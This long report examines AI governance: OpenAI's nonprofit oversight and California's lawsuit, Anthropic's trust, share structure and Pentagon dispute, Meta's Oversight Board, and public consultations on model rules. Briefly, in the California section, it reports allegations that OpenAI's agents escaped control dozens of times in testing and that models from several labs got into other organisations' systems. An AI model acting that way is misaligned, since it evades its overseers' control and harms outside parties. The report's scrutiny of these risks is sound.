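| Only the mission counts in safety and security | In the company's charter; campaigners call OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" |
| Company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Details secret; no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
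| Majority of the company's directors independent | Altman is the only manager among them, but several have business ties to OpenAI |
| Second director only on the nonprofit's board | Appointed on 9 September |
| Public report on the mission at least once a year | None published by September |

The lack of staff looks like the most important problem. Committee members are part-time directors overseeing a company that trains some of the world's most capable models, and without staff they have to rely on what its managers choose to show them. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit does not need to do, but his answer fits the campaigners' suspicion that the nonprofit's leaders see it mainly as a charity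 that gives money away.

Business ties are also common among the directors. In July 2026 OpenAI added the heads of the bank Nubank and the financial group BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both are OpenAI customers. By the campaigners' count, six of the ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The company's own board decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence, so OpenAI can satisfy the independence rule even if outsiders doubt that its directors are independent.

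The second nonprofit-only director is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano may observe the company's board but not vote on it. His appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and plainly meets the commitment as Delaware describes it, which is for two directors to stay off the company's board. California's wording calls for a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean that an existing director had to step down from the company's board. Critics have not insisted on that reading. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year, accepts that Christiano meets the requirement but calls his appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the eleven directors still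 sit on both boards.

Christiano's vote will not outweigh nine others, but he could change more than that count suggests, because the committee lacked people who could question the company's researchers as equals and he helped to develop a standard method for training language models. He is also willing to criticise OpenAI openly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

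The annual report would be an obvious place to publish such results. The memorandum sets no exact date, but "at least annually" most naturally means by late October 2026, and no report seems to have appeared by then. The campaigners want it to cover what counts as a safety decision, when the committee has intervened and what staff the committee has. OpenAI could publish all this without revealing anything useful to hackers or competitors.

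OpenAI has acted on some of the criticism. The campaigners complained that it had not updated its Preparedness Framework to reflect the restructuring or to set out safeguards for a model as capable as Astra. OpenAI had already said in August that it would revise the framework, and had paused part of its training in the meantime. The campaigners credit OpenAI for this but object that the rules should have come before the model.

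### California sues

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company and the nonprofit. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. It also claims that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations have not yet been proved in court.

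He brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to ordinary businesses. To win under the rule that only the mission counts, he would probably have to show what the directors were thinking when they made a decision, or that they had made one at all. A nuisance claim lets him concentrate on the danger to other people instead. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky practices. This would move some of the cost of an accident back to the company, as liability is supposed to do. It would also take money from a company in which the charity he supervises holds almost all its wealth.

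Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the regular meetings and timely information he negotiated in 2025 did not tell him what he needed to know. He announced that agreement in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying that the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI put safety first, but a year later he was asking a court to make it do so.

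The lawsuit eases the worry that California would favor OpenAI too much to confront it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investment in AI, half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but only after an attack that had been in the news for months. He might have found it harder to act on an unpublicized warning from inside the company.

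OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. He also said that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. His objection to blaming OpenAI alone is reasonable, because models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. It is a weaker defence of the nonprofit, because neither Anthropic nor Meta had promised two attorneys general that money would play no part in its directors' decisions about safety.

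## Anthropic: an independent trust, founder votes and the Pentagon dispute

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI by selling the Claude models. Its directors have to weigh safety against profit, while OpenAI's must leave profit out of decisions about safety. Anthropic relies more on who chooses the directors. A trust whose members own no shares in the company picks most of them, and seven of the founders control most other shareholder votes.

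### What the directors must weigh

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

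The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each of these. Suppose releasing a model would earn Anthropic $5 billion, but the directors think criminals might use it to attack hospitals. Directors of an ordinary company could refuse because lawsuits and a ruined reputation might cost shareholders more than the release earned. Anthropic's directors could refuse simply to protect patients. They could also release the model, since Delaware law protects either choice if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that some sensible person could have approved.

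Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, so the duty mostly gives directors more freedom. When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, it called this freedom "legal latitude" and acknowledged that it does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, shareholders who own at least $2 million of them can bring such a case. At the offer price of $83, that was about 24,000 shares. Shareholders would still have to show that the directors' decision was uninformed, conflicted or indefensible.

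### Trustees who own no shares

In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a different kind of shareholder, whose special share lets it choose directors with the public in mind. Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to externalities, here the risks a company creates for people who have no dealings with it and so can't bargain with it as customers, workers and suppliers can. Directors tend to put shareholders first because shareholders elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic expected the trust to concentrate on extreme events and leave ordinary commercial strategy alone.

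The trust has five seats, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. One of them was Paul Christiano, who is now a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Anthropic, the trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Later appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and, more recently, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Under the 2023 rules, trustees serve one-year terms, so the others can drop a colleague who disagrees with them by not renewing their term.

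In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, judging by the recent recruits. Trustees have to judge whether the directors they chose are asking the right questions about a model, though they don't need to be able to test it themselves.

Investors cannot appoint or remove a trustee, and the trustees lose no money if the share price falls. Nobody else outside the company elects them either. By contrast, ministers appoint the members of Britain's embryo authority, and voters can remove those ministers. Anthropic's trustees represent the public only in Pitkin's substantive sense, by looking after the public's interests as they understand them. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a careless trustee to court, but Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which has a goal instead of beneficiaries,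 so members of the public cannot sue on that basis.

The trust's power grew in stages until, in April 2026, it gained a majority of the seven board seats, within the four years that Anthropic had promised. That majority is fragile, though. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October. Its three remaining directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three board members were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and a director elected by investors. The chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not win a vote that divided the board along these lines.

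### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of them, a record that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The buyers got only one of five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
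|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

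"General votes" cover matters that shareholders ordinarily decide, including who fills the three board seats outside the trust's four. In 2023 Anthropic promised investors a seat of their own so that the board would directly represent their views. The founders' single Class F share now carries 50.1% of general votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues, so the founders can choose all three directors.

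Each remaining founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can therefore decide how to cast the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, so the Amodeis need only two allies. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

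Founder control is common in technology companies. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's shares with those of Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and the New York Times. At Meta, Zuckerberg alone can outvote all the other shareholders and choose the whole board. Anthropic's founders have less control than he does because they have to agree among themselves and do not choose most of the directors.

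The founders do have some influence over the trust's side of the board. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have independent directors nominate board candidates. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt from that rule. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the nominating committee.

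### Stopping a release and dismissing the chief executive

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready and the trustees believe it is too dangerous to release. Dario Amodei could hold it back himself. If he wants to release it, the trustees cannot order him to stop. They have to work through the board, where overruling him takes four of the seven votes.

The trust's four directors can supply those votes if they all agree. If one of them sides with Amodei, the trustees can replace that director and try again, but the release might happen first. If a seat is vacant and the remaining directors split three to three, Amodei would prevail under the tie-breaking rule that loops describes. thezvi adds that the rules for one of the trust's seats are more complicated than for the others, which matters because a one-vote majority depends on every seat.

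Liddell and Narasimhan, who form the board's safety and risk committee, are well placed to warn of a problem, but they would need the support of two more directors to act on it.

Replacing Amodei would also take a majority of the board. The trust cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but its four directors could, even if all seven founders objected. He might keep his board seat, since the founders' votes decide who holds it. The founders could also try to overrule the trust.

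### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic said it had built in "failsafe" provisions because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. These let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, adds that the required majority would grow over time. Anthropic did not publish the percentages. Critics took this to mean that shareholders could undo anything they disliked, as AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues.

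In early October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic filed the prospectus later that month, and thezvi concluded from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is the best current answer, and it fits the new share classes, because the employees' shares vote only on special matters. Public investors apparently cannot overrule the trustees by themselves.

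An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, and an employee who joins a competitor loses those votes. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed Sam Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. People who have pledged their shares to charity may be less tempted by money than OpenAI's staff were, although a charity also gets more if the share price is high. If Anthropic's founders and enough of its staff objected to a dismissal, they could take away the trust's powers without anyone resigning.

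Before the listing, nobody could turn the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss summary of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. It may be referring to this kind of power, which does not let the trust veto the release of a model.

The trust agreement and the founders' agreement are now public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists both among the 33 documents Anthropic filed with its prospectus. Critics had complained for years that they could not see the trust's terms, and Anthropic published them only as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It still redacts parts of its commercial contracts, and the trust does not have to publish its reasons for choosing or removing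 a director.

### After the founders

The founders' special share expires once most founders have left, and the employees' shares expire with it. Those who can now overrule the trust would then lose that power, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Ordinary shareholders would presumably elect the three remaining directors.

The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years, so a hostile buyer could replace only one group at a time. Many large American companies have given up this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders, and Anthropic wants it for roughly that reason. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone who does not support its mission. Directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, but only shareholders could enforce them.

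### Protection from investors, but not from money

The strongest reason to keep investors from controlling Anthropic is that shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however much harm a model does. An investor is much like the developer with assets of 500 that could cause damage of 10,000. The structure also makes it harder for a rival, or a government acting through a friendly fund, to buy control of the company. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, the structure would obstruct unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors.

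However, the founders are investors too. Together they own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, counting some options, or roughly a tenth of the company. At the offer price these were worth about $141 billion, so a delay that cut the price by a tenth would cost each founder about $2 billion. An index fund might be more careful than the founders about the risk of a large cyberattack, because it also owns shares in banks, insurers and power companies and so would bear part of the cost.

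Anthropic's contracts also put pressure on it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing power and other goods, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Google's shares carry no votes, but it has influence over Anthropic's commercial decisions because, Rijo reports, it can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

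The company nevertheless has enough money to be somewhat cautious. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and expected about $79 billion more from it. It could hold back one model for many months and still pay its bills, although it could not go without sales for years.

The case against the founders' control is that nobody outside can remove them, however badly they use their power. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, accepts that this control may protect long-term research from demands for quick profits, but worries that so few people will decide who can use Claude and for what. In Bovens's terms, the trust is a forum for the directors, because it can remove the four it elects. Neither the trust nor the founders as a group have such a forum. No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general supervises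 its mission, though an attorney general could still sue the company under the kind of law that California is using against OpenAI.

This criticism is mostly right, but giving public investors more votes would not address it. The founders would then answer to people who want a return on their money, and the public at risk would still have no vote. It would be better to let an outside body appoint one or two trustees. This would give people outside Anthropic a reason to believe that the trust is independent. If it is as independent as the company claims, Anthropic would give up little.

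On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The prospectus is more cautious. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow AI development only if the whole industry does. Still, the listing makes such promises slightly riskier to break, because shareholders who lose money can sue over misleading statements.

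### Two limits on military use

Anthropic had already faced political pressure when Amodei made that promise. It held a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It had relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

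In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work. This went much further than cancelling a contract, because companies with no part in the dispute had to stop using Claude for some of their business.

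The department's best argument is that officials who answer to an elected president, and must obey the laws Congress writes, should decide how the armed forces operate. On this view, a company that answers to neither should not be able to rule out a lawful operation, and a commander cannot safely depend on software whose maker may have trained it to refuse. Anthropic replied that it had been open about its limits, and that the government was punishing it for criticising military uses of AI. Amodei also argued in February that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He warned that surveillance law had fallen behind, because the government can buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed account of anyone's life.

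### Two courts and two definitions

The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why it won in one and lost in the other:

| | Federal court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A military procurement statute | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
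| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary committing sabotage. She also thought the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it.

The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product. The majority in Washington held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims.

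Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she did not think the law lets the government blacklist a supplier for enforcing its own limits openly and honestly. Her reading seems better suited to AI. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the department could cite those refusals as part of the case for designating any of them. The department would still have to show that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would be enough, but the majority accepted the department's judgement on those points in this case.

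The Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other parts of the government may still use Claude. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. Both courts interpreted procurement laws, and neither decided who should set limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

### Who could speak for the people affected

The government has a stronger claim than Anthropic to represent Americans, because they elected the president and Congress. But Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause would have given elected lawmakers less control than it appears to. Congress has not banned autonomous weapons, and the main American policy on them is a directive that the Defense Department wrote and can rewrite. Under the clause, the department could therefore have changed some of the limits on its own conduct. Voters also can't easily punish surveillance,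 since people seldom know that an agency is watching them.

Anthropic can claim to have served people's interests, but not that they authorised it to do so. Its limit on surveillance might protect any American, including those who support the department's position, but it doesn't cover anyone else. The limit on weapons would mostly benefit people in other countries, who have no vote in the United States and no part in choosing Anthropic's trustees, so neither Anthropic nor the department could say that those people had authorised it to speak for them. Soldiers also had an interest in the outcome, because some might be safer with a weapon that needs no human operator.

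A company also needs less authority to refuse work than a government needs to order it. If the department can buy a similar model elsewhere, Anthropic imposes its views on hardly anyone by refusing. If Claude were the only model good enough, Anthropic would in effect be setting military policy, and its lack of a public mandate would matter much more. On this view, Anthropic was entitled to turn down the work and the department to stop buying from it, but barring other companies from using Claude is harder to justify.

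The refusal is weak evidence that Anthropic's governance works. Amodei refused in February, two months before the trust had a board majority and nine months before the founders received their special share. The contract also accounted for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the designation threatened much more of its business.

The protection Anthropic offered also depends on its own contracts, which it has loosened before. If it dropped the limit on surveillance, the trustees could replace directors, but the people under surveillance would have no say and might never find out. Congress could write the same limit into law after a public debate, and neither Anthropic nor the department could then remove it alone.

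## Oversight boards and public consultations set up by technology companies

Some technology companies have given outsiders a role in their decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board whose binding rulings can overturn the company's decisions, though most rulings concern a single post. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also asked members of the public how AI models should behave. These consultations concern products that hundreds of millions of people use, but the companies can ignore the answers.

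### A board that can overrule Meta

The Oversight Board began work in 2020. Meta, then called Facebook, picked the first co-chairs and then worked with them to recruit the other founding members. Under the bylaws published by the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members now proposes candidates and the whole board votes on them. The managers of a separate company, which employs the board's staff, then formally appoint the successful candidates. Members serve three-year terms, for nine years at most. They can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct, and removal requires the agreement of the managers, the trustees and two-thirds of the other members.

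The Oversight Board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). The bylaws require them to come from seven regions of the world, but nobody elects them. They are law professors, journalists and campaigners, and apart from their geographic spread they do not resemble Facebook's users.

Meta does not pay Oversight Board members directly. It puts money into a trust, which cannot return it, and a separate company pays members every quarter under their contracts, so Meta cannot dock a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. However, according to Lawfare, Meta (then called Facebook) selected the trust's first six individual trustees. Just Security pointed out early on that Meta still had financial control because the trust would eventually have to ask it for more money.

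A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta can take the case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board received nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022 and published about a dozen decisions. When it rules that a post must come down or go back up, Meta has to comply within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must answer these recommendations publicly, normally within 60 days, but it can refuse them.

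By May 2026 the board had issued more than 200 binding rulings and received over $280 million, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). That is about $1.4 million per ruling, although the money also pays for policy advice and some of it may be unspent. This would be far too much to pay just to correct individual mistakes, so the spending makes sense only if the rulings and recommendations change how Meta treats the millions of posts that the board never sees.

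### How many recommendations Meta carried out

Members of Meta's Oversight Board often say that Meta has adopted about three-quarters of their recommendations, but that figure includes unfinished work and work that Meta says it was already doing. The board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives the figure as 74% of 317, counting recommendations that are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that the board asks Meta for proof of implementation, which is a useful check on finished work.

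Turner (2026), in Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations by the end of 2025. An appendix from Meta sorts 89 of them by status: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and 2 needing no further updates. Meta had therefore completed about a quarter of these. The share for all 326 is probably higher, since a progress report would tend to leave out recommendations that Meta completed years ago.

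Some of the changes Meta has made after recommendations from its Oversight Board affect a great many people. Meta began labelling AI-generated content in 2024, and it now tells users more often when it has removed their post because a government reported it as illegal.

Two cases from September 2026 show the difference between the Oversight Board's binding decisions and its recommendations. The board ordered Meta to remove AI-generated videos of two women, one showing a Scottish councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees and the other ridiculing a health campaigner. Meta agreed to comply within a week, according to The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes*. The board also called Meta's rules on such videos "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", but Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* reports that the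 company has made few changes to its labels and has not agreed to many of the board's earlier recommendations. Future victims will probably also have to complain to get such videos removed.

### The rules change without the board

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reports that the company also relaxed its rules on hateful posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people, and that it would now remove many kinds of rule-breaking posts only if a user reported them. These changes affected far more speech than all the Oversight Board's rulings combined. Michael McConnell, a board co-chair, told Fortune (2025) that one of the changes had surprised the board.

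A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and others urged the Oversight Board's members to resign in protest, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The board stayed in place. In April it criticized Meta for acting "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and urged the company to assess the harm its policy changes might do, according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). On the same day it ordered Meta to take down three posts about the 2024 riots in Britain.

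The board members' decision to stay was defensible, because a mass resignation would have got a few days of attention and removed the only outside body able to overturn Meta's decisions on posts. But the episode confirmed that Meta consults the board about its rules only when it wants to. Meta later asked the board for advice on extending Community Notes, a system in which users add corrections to posts, to other countries. In September 2026, after Meta had begun testing the notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, the board urged it not to let them replace professional fact-checkers.

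The board's future also depends on Meta. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding, was sending it fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. The next month Meta promised enough money to fund the board through 2028. There is no public sign that the threat has softened any ruling, and the board was as critical as ever that September. Still, an irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it, so anyone planning the board's work for 2029 has to consider what Meta will want.

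### Could a similar board oversee AI?

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose that AI companies copy the model by setting up independent bodies that would make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Each body would have irrevocable funding, and its members would come from all over the world, serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. It would judge the company by standards that managers could not change for convenience, such as human rights law or the company's existing commitments. Some of its decisions would be binding, and the company would have to respond publicly to the rest.

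Several features of the proposal would fix the Oversight Board's problems, so it has more to offer than those problems suggest. But it comes from people whose institution needs new work. The board has already begun to look beyond Meta. In July 2026 it examined leading AI models and warned that they might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). In October, the board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) addressed AI developers directly. The board would need changes to its legal documents before it could work for those companies, and by May Meta had not moved forward with those changes.

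The larger problem is that the board mostly judges Meta's decisions after they are made. If Meta wrongly removes a post, the board can order it back. A post about an election may return too late to matter, but the damage is usually limited. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it, though this does not undo an attack already carried out with the model's help. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone may have kept a copy that no ruling can recall.

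To be useful here, an AI board would have to act before a model's release. It would need access to the company's tests, experts of its own and the power to delay the release. That would make it a check in Grant and Keohane's sense. The Oversight Board allows about 90 days for a standard case, and a similar timetable could work if reviewers started while testing was under way. A developer releases only a few major models a year, so a board could review every one instead of choosing a dozen cases from a million.

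Finding a standard would be harder, because human rights law covers in detail when a state or company may restrict speech but gives much less guidance on whether a 1% chance of a serious cyberattack is too high. A board could hold a developer to its own published threshold, but only if the developer could not change that threshold as the model approached it.

The Oversight Board's method seems best suited to AI companies' more ordinary decisions, such as refusing a user's request or closing an account. These decisions are numerous and usually reversible, and one ruling can guide thousands of others. Yoshino and Lemos cite a complaint by another Board member, Suzanne Nossel, that Anthropic's written principles for Claude have no enforcement mechanism and give users no rights. A board that heard users' appeals would address both objections.

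### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

Yoshino and Lemos want a diverse board, but it would still consist of experts. *Shared Code*, by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, describes a more democratic successor, a council on which experts and members of the public would take turns serving. The council might hold a seat on the company's board. The Collective Intelligence Project had by then helped Anthropic run an experiment in public participation.

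Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles. In the version used in 2023, a model compared two possible answers, chose the one that better fitted a principle, and learned from many such choices. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, sex, income and region, to write principles of their own.

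Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and can add new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 votes per statement. The software sorted participants into two groups based on how they voted, and the organisers kept statements that were popular with both. Each statement's score was roughly the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed.

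Suppose the larger camp contains 70% of the participants. If everyone in it agrees with a statement but only 40% of the smaller camp does, the statement has 82% support overall but scores only 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. A statement that 80% of each camp agrees with has slightly less support overall but scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This scoring protects the smaller camp from being outvoted, but it also removes whatever the camps disagree about. Statements that AI should put the common good above individual rights dropped out, as did statements that it should do the reverse, so the finished constitution gave a model no guidance for cases where the two conflict.

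The organisers merged duplicates and reworded the statements for use in training. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more weight on balanced, objective answers and on accessibility for disabled people, and its principles more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, so the public's principles did not make the model less capable. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of stereotype, including those about disability and physical appearance. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to recast the question positively where the other model refused to answer. The reduction in bias is harder to interpret, because a different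 thousand people, or different wording by the organisers, might have produced a different result.

The direct effect on Anthropic's products was small. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one clause, about disability, went into the constitution of a model the company released. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026.

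The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, thinks the participants knew too little about what they were doing. It cites statements such as "AI should be more convenient" and blames the organisers for not explaining how language models work. The format does deserve this criticism, since people voted on short statements without hearing evidence or talking to each other. The criticism applies less to the participants' demand that a model "say when it doesn't know", which is simply worded and identifies one of the main faults of the models of 2023.

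### Ten grants and a survey

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to develop methods for "democratic inputs to AI". In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. The funded designs ranged from video discussions to a database of difficult cases.

One team asked Americans to help write guidelines for how an AI assistant should talk about medical advice, vaccines and wars. Participants answered open-ended questions online and voted on each other's answers. GPT-4 drafted guidelines from points that different groups agreed on, experts and members of the public revised them, and participants voted on the result. Between 75% and 81% supported the final guidelines, with at least 70% support in every group by age, sex, religion, race, education and party. The process involved more than 1,500 people, took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.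 Support was high partly because the process was designed to find agreement, but its speed weakens the usual objection that consulting the public takes too long.

Another team showed that people may accept a result they did not choose. It asked 500 Americans what an AI should consider when someone wanted advice on a subject such as abortion, and then which of those considerations were wiser than others. About 89% thought the map of values built from these answers was fair, even if it did not rank their own value highest.

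OpenAI funded teams to test ways of gathering public input on AI, but did not promise that their work would influence its models. In January 2024 it set up a small group of employees to work out how to use public input. In August 2025 it published the group's first large survey, which covered more than 1,000 people from many countries. Participants ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the document. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted amendments, adopting some and rejecting others.

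OpenAI refused to let its models write political messages tailored to particular groups, although survey participants were fairly willing to allow it. The company may well have been right, because a person judging one message has little reason to think about a campaign that sends out a million. But it settled on its reasons after seeing the answers, so nobody could have known in advance which results it would accept.

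### Measuring a change of mind

Meta chose a method called deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988. It is meant to find out what people would think about a question if they had considered it carefully, which most respondents to an ordinary poll have not. The organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population and ask the participants a set of questions. Participants then read balanced briefing material, talk in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, they answer the same questions again.

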